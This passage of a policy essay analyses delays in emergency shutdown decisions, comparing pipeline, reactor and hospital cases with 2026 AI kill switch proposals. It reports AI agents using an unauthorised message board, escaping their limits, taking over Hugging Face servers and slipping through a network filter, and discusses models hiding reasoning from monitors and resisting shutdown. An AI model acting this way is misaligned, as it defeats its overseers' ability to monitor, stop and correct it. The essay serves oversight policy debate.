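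| Rule | Total harm if the step is a pause | Total harm if the step is a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Act at every alarm | 981 | 19,620 |
| Act only if staff prove the danger | 4,545 | 5,400 |
| Act unless staff clear the alarm | 268 | 5,360 |

Reversing the burden of proof works far better for a pause than demanding proof of danger. It makes almost no difference for a shutdown, because the extra unnecessary shutdowns it causes do nearly as much harm as the disasters it prevents would have done. The rule therefore suits steps that cause little disruption and that staff can quickly undo.

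In the example, the half hour of checking avoids 713 unnecessary pauses, but the delay could also let through some of the harm from the dangerous models. If it let through more than about 8 percent of that harm, staff should pause first and check afterwards. Pausing first would be even less disruptive if they could resume as soon as they had cleared an alarm.

OpenAI's new rule might have changed the decision of 27 June. Staff knew that agents were using an unauthorised message board, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. If the alert had counted as one of the most severe, the rule would have required them to pause the test.

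It is unclear whether OpenAI staff broke the 30-minute rule on 20 September, when they took about two and a half hours to end a training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the rule on 18 August without limiting it to severe alerts. By that description, staff would have broken the rule unless they had judged the alert false. OpenAI's own wording, published eight days later, covers only the most severe alerts, and Stan gives no severity for this one. The run should have stopped automatically, which suggests that OpenAI took this kind of alert seriously, but an automatic stop may have a lower threshold than the 30-minute rule.

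Responders can also satisfy such a rule too easily. Enbridge's analysts would probably have said in good faith that they had established the alarm was false, because they believed column separation explained it. The rule would be stronger if the plan listed what counts as clearing an alert, and if someone outside the team running the test had to agree.

### Authority close to the danger

Giving the person nearest the danger the right to act removes the escalation stage. Colonial Pipeline's supervisor could shut down the line without finding an executive. But this person may not know what an order would do elsewhere. If Fukushima's operators had been allowed to vent Unit 1 without asking anyone, they might have done so without knowing that people in Okuma were still at home.

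Hospitals have tested a preset trigger, combined with authority for staff to act on it, in a randomised trial, which is rare for any remedy for delay. The MERIT study, published by Ken Hillman and colleagues in 2005, covered 23 Australian hospitals. At 12 of them, staff could call an emergency team as soon as a patient's breathing, pulse or other signs passed set limits. These hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was about the same, at 5.3 per 1,000 in the hospitals with the trigger and 5.9 in the others.

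Part of the reason may be that staff often did not call the team. The team had visited only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what the rule would achieve if everyone followed it, but it does show that permission to act and a clear threshold are not enough to make people act.

### Protection for false alarms

Some of that reluctance may come from fear of the consequences. Legal protection is meant to reduce that fear, but it helps only where blame is lopsided. In the earlier example, lopsided blame raised the mayor's action threshold to 20 percent, while the town's was 5 percent. If protection halved the blame for false alarms, the mayor's threshold would fall to 10 percent. But if the mayor already faced full blame for a miss, the same protection would lower the threshold to 2.5 percent, and the mayor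 would order too many evacuations.

Legal protection works only if officials know about it and trust it, and it can't protect them from angry voters. Louisiana law already shielded local governments and their employees from most lawsuits over emergency work when New Orleans Mayor Ray Nagin reportedly hesitated over the city's liability before Hurricane Katrina.

A 2025 California law protects employees who assess safety risks at large AI developers. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger if they had reasonable cause to believe in it, even if they turn out to be wrong. But the protection covers only reporting and does not give them the right to stop a model.

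### The shutdown proposals of 2026

In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's two most powerful AI models taken offline, although no rule had been written for that purpose. The Commerce Department issued an export control directive on 12 June, after officials concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that officials had to improvise with a trade measure that gave them no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. The episode supports his argument, but it also shows that a government can act on a feared disaster before it happens.

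Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, propose a procedure in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the U.S. House of Representatives received on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Stan reports that the Hugging Face breach led them to introduce it. But the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the breach, so the breach may have sped up the bill's introduction but did not inspire its text.

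The draft applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to cut off a single user, stop the system for everyone, or shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

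The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other three kinds require no damage: interference with an instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitor, and loss of control, which the draft defines as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

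This trigger is too broad in one way, because a system that misunderstood an instruction at a power station could count as out of control under a literal reading. It is also too narrow, because the incident must already have happened. Evidence of a "credible risk" matters only when the secretary writes the rules on what companies must be able to do, such as slow a system down, disable one ability or switch customers to an older version. The secretary could not use the new emergency power to act on a risk, as Commerce Department officials did in June.

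The power would probably not have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face breach either. The draft excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only technology that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI was using that model internally. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company is no longer a test in a controlled environment, but the draft would still not cover a model used internally.

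A secretary who relied on companies' incident reports could stop a slow disaster but would learn of a fast one too late. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, while OpenAI's agents took over Hugging Face servers in less than a day.

The draft favours caution once the secretary gives an order. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. A company that disobeys could be fined up to $20 million a day. The draft sets no standard of evidence for switching the system back on, although premature restarts caused much of the damage at Enbridge. It also does not protect a company from its customers' claims if it shuts down a harmless system by mistake.

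The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require companies to build a shutdown button for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Stan reports that the companies would keep control of the button. This leaves the decision to people close to the danger, but they would lose money by pressing it.

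On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul said that Congress risked killing innovation if it rushed to act before understanding the technology. The day before, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported that senators said none of the Senate's AI bills was moving.

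Two days after Paul's objection, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models and to check regularly that it works. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances `Kill Switch'* (2026) names the Government Operations Agency as in charge. The order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

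*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), issued on 23 September, lists a requirement for companies to install a switch among the "proposals under consideration" and names four outside experts to advise on the proposals. The order itself does not impose that requirement. Another proposal would place independent assessors inside AI companies to verify safety claims. The assessors might also notice danger sooner than an agency working from outside.

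| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | The company | Not settled |
| On what evidence | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | The company's own judgement | Not settled |
| What they could stop | Large commercial AI systems, in whole or in part | Superintelligent models | The most powerful models |
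| Status | In the House since 23 July | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September | Signed on 18 September, with the switch still a proposal |

Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The objection fits the Kennedy bill and the California order, but it is less fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which specifies all three, though not always well.

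### Warning levels and preparedness plans

One threshold is enough when there is only one action to take, but less disruptive steps are worth taking sooner. Several groups have therefore proposed levels of seriousness. The Institute for Security and Technology's five-level scale ranks incidents by how far people can still reverse them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, instead uses severity and persistence, with levels that rise from minor deviations to bounded and then strict loss of control.

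Levels like these give people in different organisations a common vocabulary, which the officials in Taft, Louisiana, lacked when the chemical plant exploded. The levels shorten delays only if each one has an action attached. Reversibility is also hard to judge early. In July, OpenAI's staff thought that rebuilding their server had fixed the problem, so they might have assigned the incident a low level just before it became much worse.

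RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) is closer to a plan, with recommendations on detecting, escalating and containing an incident. Apollo Research focuses more on what companies can do before any warning, by limiting where they use a model, what tools it has and what it may do without permission. If a model has no internet access, for example, nobody has to order it disconnected. But such limits also make a model less useful, and OpenAI's agents got around the limits placed on them.

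### Reactor vents after Fukushima

After 2011, regulators did more to make venting easier than to make the decision to vent automatic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered better vents in 2012 for reactors with containments like those at Fukushima, and strengthened the order in 2013. The vents must work even after fuel has melted. Operators must be able to open them from the control room or another place they can safely reach, and the installed equipment must work for 24 hours without the plant's normal power. Japan's 2013 rules require filtered vents on reactors of this type.

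These changes fit what went wrong at Unit 1, where workers spent hours trying to open the valves. A pre-set trigger would have saved little time once Yoshida had the pressure reading, because he ordered preparations quickly. A filter also lowers C, because it traps much of the radioactive material. Operators can justify venting on weaker evidence and have less reason to wait until every neighbour has left. No severe accident has tested the new vents, so nobody has shown that they would shorten a real delay.

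### Broken switches and unforeseen dangers

A kill switch can fail, as the vent valves did and as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September. Stan cites experts who doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world designed to keep working when one part fails. A company may not control all of them. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would remove human hesitation but make any failure of the switch more serious. Regular drills would help, but a drill that switches off a live service disrupts its customers.

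A trigger can work as designed and still miss an emergency that planners did not expect. Hallett's first report, in 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans assumed influenza. Similarly, it is hard to imagine anyone at OpenAI writing a rule in April 2026 about agents leaving notes for each other in a software store. A broader rule, such as stopping any run in which an agent communicates without permission, would have covered that case. Broad rules cause more false alarms, but these are tolerable if the rule requires only a short pause.

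AI adds a difficulty that dams and viruses do not, because a model trained while developers are monitoring its written reasoning may learn to leave out whatever would raise an alarm. Fortune reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to keep the risk small. A second trigger based on network traffic would not depend on what a model writes about its intentions, although the agent in September reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network filter.
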